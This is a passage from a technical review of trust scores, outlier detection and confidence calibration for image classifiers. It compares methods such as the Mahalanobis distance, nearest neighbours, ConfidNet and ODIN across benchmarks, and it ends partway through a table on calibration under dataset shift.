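### Distance without the ratio

Outlier detectors often use distance alone. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the features normally vary. For each class c, the method computes the average feature vector μ_c of the training examples. It also estimates a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how the features vary around these averages. The squared distance from an input with features h to class c is

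(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the class average is (0, 0). The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both at an ordinary distance of 10 from the average. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 100 for the first point and 1 for the second, because a deviation of 10 is ten standard deviations for the first feature and only one for the second.

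The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class, so unusual inputs get low scores. The full method first shifts the input slightly towards that class, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes as a way to improve performance. It then computes a score at every layer and combines the scores with logistic regression. Using earlier layers could help with feature overlap. The basic score needs only labelled training data, but fitting the layer weights requires examples of both familiar and unusual inputs.

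The method assumes that the features of each class follow a single normal distribution. If a class forms two separate clusters, such as birds in flight and birds on the ground, its average may lie in the empty space between them. An outlier there would look typical of the class.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the k-th nearest training example in feature space, whatever its class. It uses the features of the second-to-last layer and divides each feature vector by its length before measuring the distance.

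The cut-off for this distance can be set using familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) follows a procedure that computes the distance for every example in a reference set and sorts the results. To reject 5% of familiar inputs with a set of 10,000 examples, the cut-off would be the 9,500th smallest distance. This controls how many familiar inputs the detector rejects, but not how many outliers it accepts.

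Dividing a feature vector by its length can hide how extreme an input is. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero, and no two vectors of length 1 can be more than 2 apart. Plain distance therefore loses its advantage over the Trust Score for remote inputs if they differ from familiar ones only in the length of their feature vectors. The outliers in Pearce and colleagues' examples differed from familiar images partly in this length, which the method discards.

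Both distance methods assume that outliers have unusual features, so they miss those whose features overlap with a known class. Both also ignore which class the classifier predicted, so they can miss ordinary errors, such as when a familiar image lies close to one class but belongs to another. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how well the Mahalanobis score detects errors on familiar images. Its AUROC was 76% on handwritten digits, 60% on clothing and 56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90%, 91% and 84% for confidence.

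### Learning how much to trust the neighbours

The Trust Score always uses the same formula. Xiong, Li and colleagues proposed a method called NeighborAgg that learns from data how much weight to give to the neighbours and how much to the classifier. It finds the K nearest training examples in every class and turns each distance into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−distance)

With ten classes and K = 5, this gives 50 numbers. A small network takes these and the classifier's ten probabilities, and outputs a new score for each class. The trust score is the new score for the class the classifier predicted. The small network trains on labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, so that it learns how the classifier performs on new inputs.

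For Landsat, a set of satellite measurements, the researchers compared the weights that the network had learned for each class. Classes with large weights on the neighbours tended to have a small weight on the classifier's probability, with a correlation of −0.90. So the method relied on whichever source was more useful for each class.

The table shows AUROCs for error detection on three tabular datasets.

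| Dataset and classifier | Confidence | Trust Score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 85.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Letters, neural network | 90.7% | 88.5% | 95.0% |
| Landsat, logistic regression | 88.1% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Landsat, neural network | 84.4% | 88.1% | 91.8% |
| Credit-card defaults, logistic regression | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Credit-card defaults, neural network | 69.0% | 60.2% | 69.7% |

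On the letters, the Trust Score was far better than confidence for logistic regression but worse for the neural network. Logistic regression can only draw straight boundaries between classes, so it probably misses a lot of information that the neighbours contain. On credit-card defaults, the Trust Score was worse than confidence for both classifiers, perhaps because often only some of the people with similar records default. NeighborAgg had the highest AUROC of the three methods in every row, but its lead over confidence on credit-card defaults was small.

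On images, NeighborAgg did about as well as the Trust Score. Both had an AUROC of 96.4% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, NeighborAgg had 87.5%, compared with 87.0% for the Trust Score.

Xiong, Li and colleagues treat outlier detection as a different goal and do not claim that NeighborAgg achieves it. Judging by its similarity formula, NeighborAgg would probably have trouble with remote inputs. At a distance of 20 from every neighbour, each similarity is about 0.000000002, so the score depends almost entirely on the classifier's probabilities. In a ReLU network, these are likely to be overconfident at such distances. The score might still be lower than for a familiar input with the same probabilities, but the training data contain no examples that would ensure this. The researchers suggest that inputs far from their neighbours in every class are likely to be outliers, but detecting them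 this way would mean using the distances directly.

### Training a network to know when it is wrong

A network can learn to output a trust score instead of comparing an input with stored examples. This is difficult because the training data contain the right class for each input but not the right level of trust.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, give the classifier a second output c between 0 and 1. They compare their method to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose some marks for each one. During training, the method blends the network's probabilities p with the correct label y:

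p′ = c p + (1 − c) y

The loss is then

−ln(p′ for the correct class) − λ ln c

A low c brings the blended prediction closer to the right answer, which reduces the first term. But it also increases the second term, which is the penalty for the hint. The network therefore does best if c is low only for inputs that it would otherwise get wrong.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61 when c is 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.84 when c is 0.42. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 2/3 or more, the loss is lowest when c is 1. At test time there are no hints, and c serves as the trust score.

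During training, c often drifted towards 1 for every input. DeVries and Taylor prevented this by setting a target for the average of −ln c and adjusting λ after each training step to keep the average near it. They also gave hints on only half the examples in each batch, because otherwise the network sometimes relied on hints instead of learning difficult cases.

The method needs training examples that the network gets wrong. Large networks can classify every training image correctly, and the trust score c then becomes low for images that should be easy. To keep some images difficult, DeVries and Taylor used data augmentation, including Cutout, which hides part of each image.

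In almost all of DeVries and Taylor's tests, the score c separated familiar images from outliers better than softmax confidence did, even though the network had not trained on outliers. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 92.9% to 95.7% on a combined set of outlier photographs. To choose a threshold without using outliers, they took the one that best separated correct from wrong predictions on familiar images. This raised the average of the error rates on familiar images and outliers only from 9.7% to 10.6%. For a DenseNet, the average rose from 10.9% to 12.7%, worse than the 11.8% for softmax confidence with a threshold chosen the same way.

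These outliers mostly showed things like bedrooms and churches, which are very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. According to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the performance of such methods on harder kinds of shift still needs study.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) propose a different target, the probability that the network gives to the true class, because confidence can be high even if the prediction is wrong. If a network gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2 for a picture of a dog, its confidence is 0.7 but its true-class probability is only 0.2.

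With K classes, a prediction is right if the true class has a probability above 1/2, because no other class can have a higher one. It is wrong if the true class has a probability below 1/K, because the K probabilities average 1/K and at least one other class must be above that. Between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction could be right or wrong. Corbière and colleagues found that few predictions on CIFAR-10 fell in this range.

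Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so the researchers trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. ConfidNet takes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, passes them through five more layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the true-class probability. The classifier stays fixed, so its accuracy does not change. In a second stage, the researchers copy the classifier's earlier layers and adjust the copy to give ConfidNet better features.

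The table shows AUROCs for detecting errors on familiar images.

| Dataset and classifier | Confidence | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small fully connected network | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| House numbers, small convolutional network | 93.2% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.5% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
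| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 86.3% |

ConfidNet was better than confidence in all five tests, but by less than 1 point. The Trust Score was worse than confidence in four of them. One of the four was CIFAR-10, where Xiong, Li and colleagues found it 3 points better, so the ranking probably depends on the network. Corbière and colleagues suggest that the Trust Score does worse because distances become less meaningful in spaces with many dimensions. They add that searching a large dataset for neighbours is slow and takes a lot of memory.

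ConfidNet has the same problem with rare errors as DeVries and Taylor's method. The CIFAR-100 network classified 95.6% of its training images correctly but only 66.0% of held-out ones, so errors on the training images are misleadingly rare. Training ConfidNet on held-out images instead gave worse results on most datasets. For the small fully connected digit network, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors fell from 57% to 33%. The held-out set contained too few errors to learn from, and enlarging it would have left less data to train the classifier.

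Predicting the true-class probability also worked better than predicting only whether the classifier was right. On CIFAR-10, the same measure was 49.9% with the true-class probability and 48.0% with right-or-wrong labels. Corbière and colleagues think the probability gives ConfidNet more detailed information about each example, which is useful when errors are scarce. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve the results further.

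ConfidNet does not always beat confidence. In Xiong, Li and colleagues' tests with a neural network on the letters dataset, ConfidNet's AUROC was 79.9%, compared with 90.7% for confidence. They argue that the method relies on the classifier being overconfident, which is not true of every network.

Outliers are a more basic difficulty. They belong to none of the known classes, so their true-class probability is undefined. ConfidNet also trains only on familiar inputs, so its training does not determine what it should output for an outlier. In his thesis, Corbière developed a separate measure, KLoS, to detect errors and outliers together. KLoS uses evidential networks, which can represent a lack of evidence as well as confusion between classes.

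Learned scores can also fail far from the training data. If the second network's hidden layers use ReLU, Hein and colleagues' argument about regions applies to it too. As an input moves away along a ray, the value entering the final sigmoid eventually rises or falls linearly, unless it stays constant. The trust score then approaches 1 or 0. Training on familiar inputs does not determine which limit it approaches in a given direction, so a learned score can be as overconfident about a remote input as the classifier whose errors it is supposed to predict.

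## Do trust scores beat the model's own confidence on unfamiliar inputs?

Some trust scores detect far outliers much better than softmax confidence does. They usually help less with near outliers, and none of them consistently beats confidence at detecting errors on shifted inputs. The best score changes with the dataset, the network and the training method, so a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

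### Why fair comparisons are hard

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues identify four research fields that rarely tested their methods against each other: error detection, outlier detection, selective classification (where a model may decline to answer) and uncertainty quantification. For example, ConfidNet and the method of DeVries and Taylor both train a network to output a trust score, but nobody had compared them before this paper.

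The usual measures can also be misleading. Some methods change the classifier as well as adding a score. If the change makes the classifier worse, the extra errors may be easy to detect, which raises the AUROC for error detection. In outlier detection, the AUROC rewards high scores for all familiar inputs, even those the classifier gets wrong.

Many scores also have adjustable settings. According to *OpenOOD v1.5*, several earlier papers, including the one that introduced the Mahalanobis score, chose these settings using the same outliers as in the test. The benchmark leaves out two common sets of outliers because obvious image artefacts made them trivial to detect.

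### Tuning on one set of outliers and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a stricter procedure called OD-test, which uses three datasets:

1. Train the classifier or other model behind the score on a dataset of familiar images.
2. Choose the score's threshold using a second dataset as outliers.
3. Measure how accurately the score separates new familiar images from outliers in a third dataset.

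The test contains equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researchers repeated it with every compatible combination of their datasets, for a total of 308 experiments per method.

One method was an ordinary classifier trained to tell the familiar images from the outliers in step 2. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third, a drop that a test with only two datasets would not have shown.

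Simple methods did well on small grey images, where the pixel distance to the nearest training images was as good as the other methods or better. On larger colour photographs, the accuracy of this distance was close to 50%. ODIN was the best method on the photographs, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. It slightly changes the pixels to raise the network's confidence, divides the logits by a large temperature and uses the resulting softmax confidence as its score. It relies on confidence rising more for familiar images than for outliers.

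These figures depend on the threshold as well as the ranking. A score could rank the new outliers well and still have low accuracy because the threshold from step 2 doesn't suit them. This is realistic, since a deployed system needs a threshold, but the figures are not comparable with AUROCs. The networks also date from 2018 or earlier.

### A measure that counts the errors people would see

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower values are better. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. To compute the AURC, evaluators accept predictions one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and average the risk over all steps.

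Suppose two classifiers each make five predictions. Classifier A makes one error, which its score ranks fourth. Classifier B makes two errors, which its score ranks fourth and fifth.

| Predictions accepted | Risk, classifier A | Risk, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average (AURC) | 0.09 | 0.13 |

B's AUROC for error detection is 1, because B ranks all its errors below its correct predictions, while A's is 0.75. But at every level of coverage, someone using B would see at least as many errors as someone using A. The AURC accounts for this and is better for A.

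*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) cites an argument that the AURC also has a flaw, in that it does not properly reflect the performance of the whole system. The paper also reports a newer version, the AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all predictions, accepted or not. This gives less weight to errors at the top of the ranking. With five predictions, an error ranked first adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error ranked last, but only 5 times as much to the AUGRC.

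### Confidence compared with other scores under shift

Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from all four fields on six image datasets. The shifted inputs included corrupted photographs, tissue slides from another hospital, and animals or objects from unseen sub-classes of known classes. The outliers came from other datasets or from classes left out of training. When testing outliers, they removed misclassified familiar images so that these would not affect the result.

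The table compares confidence with the Mahalanobis score for a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. The values are AURCs multiplied by 1,000. They depend on how many outliers a test contains, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 62.5 | 95.1 |
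| Wildlife photographs, shifted | 70.6 | 170 |
| ImageNet photographs, unseen sub-classes | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as outliers | 192 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers | 404 | 410 |
| CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as outliers | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 as outliers | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| Wildlife photographs, with unseen classes as outliers | 267 | 360 |

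Confidence was better on all the familiar and shifted images. The Mahalanobis score was better on three of the five outlier sets, mostly by a small margin.

The learned scores were also unreliable. On shifted wildlife photographs, a small convolutional network had a worse (higher) AURC with ConfidNet (144) and DeVries and Taylor's score (100) than with plain confidence (70). ConfidNet beat plain confidence on the shifted tissue slides, with 132 compared with 143. But across all the shifts, Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method outperformed simple softmax baselines, which include the average confidence over 50 runs with Monte Carlo dropout.

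Which method does better depends on the measure. On familiar CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet ranks errors better than the dropout average according to AUROC. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so it had the better (lower) AURC, at 67.0 compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet.

The researchers also found that rounding makes confidence look worse than it is. Computers often store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which rounds anything above about 0.99999997 to 1. A very confident network then gives many inputs the same score, so they can't be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of confidence for detecting errors was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. A trust score could therefore beat 32-bit confidence without containing better information.

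### Near and far outliers

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares scores on outliers only and uses separate outliers for tuning. The table shows AUROCs, in per cent, for near and far outliers. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. ASH removes part of the network's feature values and rescales the rest before computing a score from the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
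|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 89.8 / 92.9 | 79.1 / 90.4 | 70.7 / 83.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On full ImageNet, ASH beat confidence by more than 10 points on far outliers but only 2 points on near ones. On CIFAR-10, ASH was the worst score in the table and distance to the nearest neighbours was the best, but that distance did worse than confidence on ImageNet's near outliers. ODIN, which came first on large images in OD-test, did worse than confidence on all three sets of near outliers.

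The benchmark also included Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on outliers. On CIFAR-10, it reached 94.8% on near outliers and 96.0% on far ones, better than any score added to an ordinary network. On ImageNet-200, it reached 84.8% on near outliers, slightly better than the model's own confidence, but only 89.0% on far outliers, slightly worse than confidence. According to the benchmark paper, this is because training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. The benchmark did not include the method on full ImageNet, where training outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers are hard to find.

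In another experiment, shifted images counted as familiar, so a good detector should accept a blurry photo of a dog but reject an animal of an unknown class. On ImageNet's near outliers, the AUROC of most scores fell by more than 10 points, and that of the model's own confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. This suggests that many detectors reject shifted images along with outliers.

### Does the order hold for other networks?

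Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared more than 20 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pre-trained vision transformer. They used four sets of small photographs and sorted the outliers into near, mid and far groups. They grouped the leading scores whose average ranks did not differ significantly, rather than naming a single winner.

Confidence was among the best scores for detecting errors on familiar images with both networks. So was a form of entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability. The leading scores for outliers were different for each network:

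- On the convolutional network, the largest logit and energy (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits) did well on near outliers. Scores based on neighbours, class averages or the distance to a class boundary did better on mid and far outliers.
- On the transformer, the leaders were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, and a score that measures how well the main patterns in the training features can reconstruct the input's features.

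The researchers attribute the difference to the shape of the features. In the convolutional network, each class tends to form a tight cluster around its average, so the distance to that average is informative. The transformer's features keep more of the structure from pre-training, and its classes are less tightly clustered.

The ranking of trust scores can be unstable. GradNorm was one of the best scores on this transformer, but in *OpenOOD v1.5* its AUROC on CIFAR-10's near outliers was only 54.9% with a convolutional network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that their results may not apply to newer networks and say they did not fully check whether the transformer had seen the outlier classes in pre-training.

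The training method affects outlier detection even when the network design stays the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. Averaged over all the scores, outlier detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the level of the standard network, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. The researchers attribute the decline to training methods such as mixup, which narrow the range of the largest logits and so increase the overlap between familiar images and outliers.

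Some scores declined much more than others. ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values, had an AUROC of 93.7% on far outliers in *OpenOOD v1.5* with the standard ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct declined markedly with more accurate versions of the network. Scores based on the geometry or statistics of the features were more stable, so someone who doesn't know how a network was trained may prefer these.

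Newer models that compare images with text have the same problem. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores on 17 sets of familiar images with CLIP, a model that matches an image to the most similar class name. With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every score let more than 80% of the outliers pass on at least one dataset. The best score changed when the researchers replaced CLIP with another model.

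Part of the reason is that softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. An image with logits of 10, 8 and 8 gets the same confidence as one with logits of 2, 0 and 0, although the first matches its class much better in absolute terms. On photographs of birds, 23% of outliers passed as familiar when scored by softmax confidence, but only 2% when scored by the largest logit. On ImageNet, familiar images stand out by matching one class much better than the rest, and softmax confidence works better than the largest logit.

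The choice of measure can also change which score ranks higher. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ranks scores on eight tasks. Energy did slightly better than softmax confidence by AUROC, with an average rank of 10.6 compared with 11.3. Confidence did better when scores were ranked by the share of outliers they accept at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, with an average rank of 9.1 compared with 11.6. Several other scores ranked ahead of both on either measure.

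Neither Jaeger and colleagues, *OpenOOD v1.5*, nor Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the original Trust Score of Jiang and colleagues, so its performance on unfamiliar inputs is less well known than that of plain distance scores.

### Chest X-rays and other applied tests

In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Berger, Paschali and colleagues tested whether results on ordinary photographs carry over to medical images. They first used CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers, then two tasks with chest X-rays. One X-ray classifier distinguished an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, with fractures as outliers. The other distinguished lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, with fractures and pneumonia as outliers. The table shows AUROCs for outlier detection.

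| Score | CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Heart or collapsed lung | Opacity or fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Confidence of an ensemble | 96.0% | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| ODIN | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |

The Mahalanobis score was the best on photographs but close to chance on the X-rays. In the last task, the model's own confidence had an AUROC below 50%, so an outlier was more likely than not to get higher confidence than a familiar X-ray. Only ODIN did well on all three tasks.

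ODIN's success on the X-rays came from changing the pixels. Doing this without raising the temperature gave almost the same AUROC, but it also pushed every prediction to very high confidence. Berger and colleagues found that a temperature of 5 restored good calibration in the heart and collapsed-lung task, whereas the 1,000 used for CIFAR-10 made the model underconfident.

Larger medical studies also give mixed results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe one from 2023, *Understanding silent failures in medical image classification*, which covered skin images, chest X-rays, microscopy and lung scans. No advanced score consistently beat the model's own confidence at detecting errors under shifts such as image noise or a change of data source. But in OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark of 24 scores on 14 medical datasets, scores based on features usually did better than those based on probabilities.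 The earlier study tested how well scores detect errors, while OpenMIBOOD tested how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

Trust scores can do much worse outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on networks that predict the properties of materials, in 264 combinations of task and model. These networks output a number instead of class probabilities, so they have no softmax confidence to compare the scores with. Every score that needed no labelled outliers had a median AUROC within 0.01 of random guessing (0.5), and the best of them averaged only 0.531.

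### Outliers with familiar features

Berger and colleagues first suspected that the Mahalanobis score failed on X-rays because the features had too many dimensions, but reducing the number of dimensions did not improve the AUROC. When they plotted the features in two dimensions, the house numbers formed a group separate from the CIFAR-10 classes. The X-rays with fractures largely overlapped with those of the known diseases, which also overlapped with each other.

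This is another case of feature overlap. A classifier can distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung without keeping information about broken ribs, so an X-ray with a fracture can end up with the same final features as a familiar one.

If 40% of outliers have final features that are indistinguishable from those of familiar inputs, a distance score based on those features can rank these outliers correctly only half of the time. Even if it ranks the other 60% correctly every time, its AUROC can't exceed 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The same limit applies to softmax confidence, which also depends only on the final features.

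ODIN may avoid this limit because its pixel changes depend on every layer of the network. Two images with the same final features can respond differently to such changes.

Defenders of distance scores can argue, with some evidence, that the features are at fault and better pre-training would fix them. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet with DINOv2, a model of the same size that learned its features from a large collection of unlabeled images. DINOv2, with only a new final layer trained on ImageNet, detected near and far outliers better in every comparison. CLIP detected far outliers better, but its results on near ones were mixed.

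However, those comparisons used softmax confidence and the largest logit as scores. Better features improved the baseline too, so they don't necessarily give distance scores an advantage. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis score did worse than confidence on every type of shift, even though it used a pre-trained transformer. Pre-training on ImageNet also did not help with wildlife photographs. On familiar photographs, the AURC of confidence (lower is better) was 86 with the transformer and 62 with the small convolutional network.

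Another reply is that distance scores are meant to detect outliers, so judging them by errors on shifted inputs is unfair. This is reasonable if a system uses confidence to detect errors and a separate score to detect outliers. De la Jara and colleagues propose a related approach for outliers, which combines an existing score with two others. One measures how well the image matches its best class, and the other measures how clearly that class stands out. The system converts each score to a percentile among familiar images and uses the lowest of the three, so a high value on one cannot make up for a low value on another. When the existing score was softmax confidence, this reduced the average share of outliers that passed as familiar from 42.6% to 30.5%. They still recommend retesting a detector whenever the familiar data or the model changes.

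## Can outlier data and distance scores correct the reported probabilities?

A trust score can flag a prediction, but it leaves the classifier's probability unchanged. If a network gives an X-ray a 93% probability of showing a collapsed lung and a distance score marks the image as unusual, the doctor still reads "93%". Correcting the number requires using the distance score or outlier data to calculate the probability. Several methods do this, usually by changing the temperature. They often improve calibration on shifted inputs, but much of the gain may come from lowering confidence on every input, and calibration on familiar data often gets worse.

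### Early tests of corrected confidence

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of improving a network's probabilities on images, text and advertising data. They corrupted photographs in 16 ways, each at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly corrupted images, and although the ECE rose significantly with stronger corruption, it was still better than with no correction.

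Ensembles were the best calibrated under larger shifts, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the extra size of an ensemble does not explain its advantage.

In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020), Li and Hoiem tested a way to use a trust score to adjust the reported probability. Their test images belonged to the known classes but differed from the training data in natural ways. For example, they trained a network to recognise gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59 and tested it on children and older people. Other networks had to classify cats and dogs of new breeds, or animals of new species.

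The table shows the ECE. The ensembles average ten networks.

| Task | Familiar, uncorrected | Unfamiliar, uncorrected | Unfamiliar, temperature scaling | Unfamiliar, ensemble with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.077 |
| Cat or dog | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Type of animal | 0.048 | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

Temperature scaling helped on the unfamiliar images but left most of the error in place. Li and Hoiem therefore tried a temperature that rises with the novelty of the input:

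T(x) = T_0 + T_1 × novelty(x)

The novelty score came from the outlier detector ODIN and was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If T_0 is 1.5 and T_1 is 1, images with the lowest scores get a temperature of 1.5 and those with the highest get 2.5.

The researchers chose T_0 and T_1 on held-out familiar images, and the best value of T_1 was usually zero, which reduces the method to ordinary temperature scaling. They suggest the images contained too little novelty to show how much the temperature should rise.

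The method worked much better with the two numbers chosen on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces. The average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, was 0.297 with the novelty score, 0.328 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.313 with an ensemble, all adjusted on the same mixture. Lower is better. The novelty score therefore contained useful information, but familiar data alone was not enough to choose the two numbers well.

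### Four ways to adjust the correction

One response is to choose the temperature using data that looks less like the training data. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) adds random amounts of Gaussian noise to the calibration set, the held-out images used to choose the temperature. The network makes more mistakes on the noisy images, so the best temperature is higher. This reduced the average ECE across different levels of shift for every network design in the study. But the noise has to lower accuracy by about as much as the later shift does, and nobody knows in advance how much that will be.

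Density-aware calibration instead uses distances to the training data. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, give each input its own temperature:

T(x) = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + … + w_L s_L

Here s_1 to s_L are the distances, in each of the network's L layers, from the input's features to their k-th nearest neighbour among the training examples. The weights on these distances must be positive, because a negative weight would give outliers higher confidence. Tomani and colleagues choose the weights by minimising the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels on held-out images similar to the training data. Temperature scaling or another standard method can then adjust the result further.

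A temperature that varies between inputs can correct their ranking by confidence as well as the confidences themselves. Suppose a two-class network has a gap of 3 between its logits for a familiar image and a gap of 4 for an outlier. Their confidences are 0.95 and 0.98, and any single temperature would leave the outlier with the higher confidence. Suppose the method uses one layer, with w_0 = 1 and w_1 = 2, and the distances are 0.2 for the familiar image and 0.9 for the outlier. The temperatures are then 1.4 and 2.8, so the confidences become 0.90 for the familiar image and 0.81 for the outlier.

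The table shows the ECE in per cent, averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Density-aware plus temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M (pre-trained) | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B (pre-trained) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

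Adding the distances to temperature scaling lowered the ECE for all 12 networks in the study, although for two of them by 0.03 points or less. For ViT-B, a transformer, it only reversed the increase in ECE that temperature scaling had caused. The distances did not help every other correction method. With one that uses a small neural network, they raised the ECE of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 11.0% to 15.0%.

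Density-aware calibration does not remove overconfidence on inputs extremely far from the training data. The distances it uses cannot exceed 2 if the feature vectors have length 1, so the temperature in the example above cannot exceed 5. On such inputs, a ReLU network's logit gap could reach 40, which gives a confidence of 0.9997 even at a temperature of 5.

Energy-based calibration uses the logits instead of distances. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, start from an ordinary fixed temperature and adjust it with the energy score, which depends on the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The method has four steps:

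1. Find the fixed temperature T_0 on familiar data.
2. Fit a bell curve, P_1, to the energies of correctly classified images.
3. Fit another bell curve, P_2, to the energies of misclassified images and a set of outliers.
4. Set each input's temperature to T_0 − θ_1 P_1 + θ_2 P_2, where P_1 and P_2 are the heights of the curves at the input's energy.

The method sets the weights θ_1 and θ_2 using the familiar images and outliers together. If T_0 is 1.5 and both weights are 1, an input with P_1 = 0.6 and P_2 = 0.1 gets a temperature of 1.0, and swapping the values of P_1 and P_2 raises it to 2.0. This correction also disappears far from the training data. If the logits are extremely large, the energy lies far outside both curves, so P_1 and P_2 are close to zero and the temperature returns to T_0.

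The simplest method adds outliers to the calibration set and fits one temperature as usual. Each outlier gets a label that spreads the probability evenly over the known classes, as in outlier training. The network does not change, so this method needs far less computation than outlier training, and the predicted classes stay the same.

### Tests on real shifts

The papers that introduced these methods mostly tested them on artificially corrupted images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested them on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, using 420 models.

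| Task | Classes | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 (living things) | 17 | Sub-types of the known classes |
| Entity30 (varied photographs) | 30 | Sub-types of the known classes |
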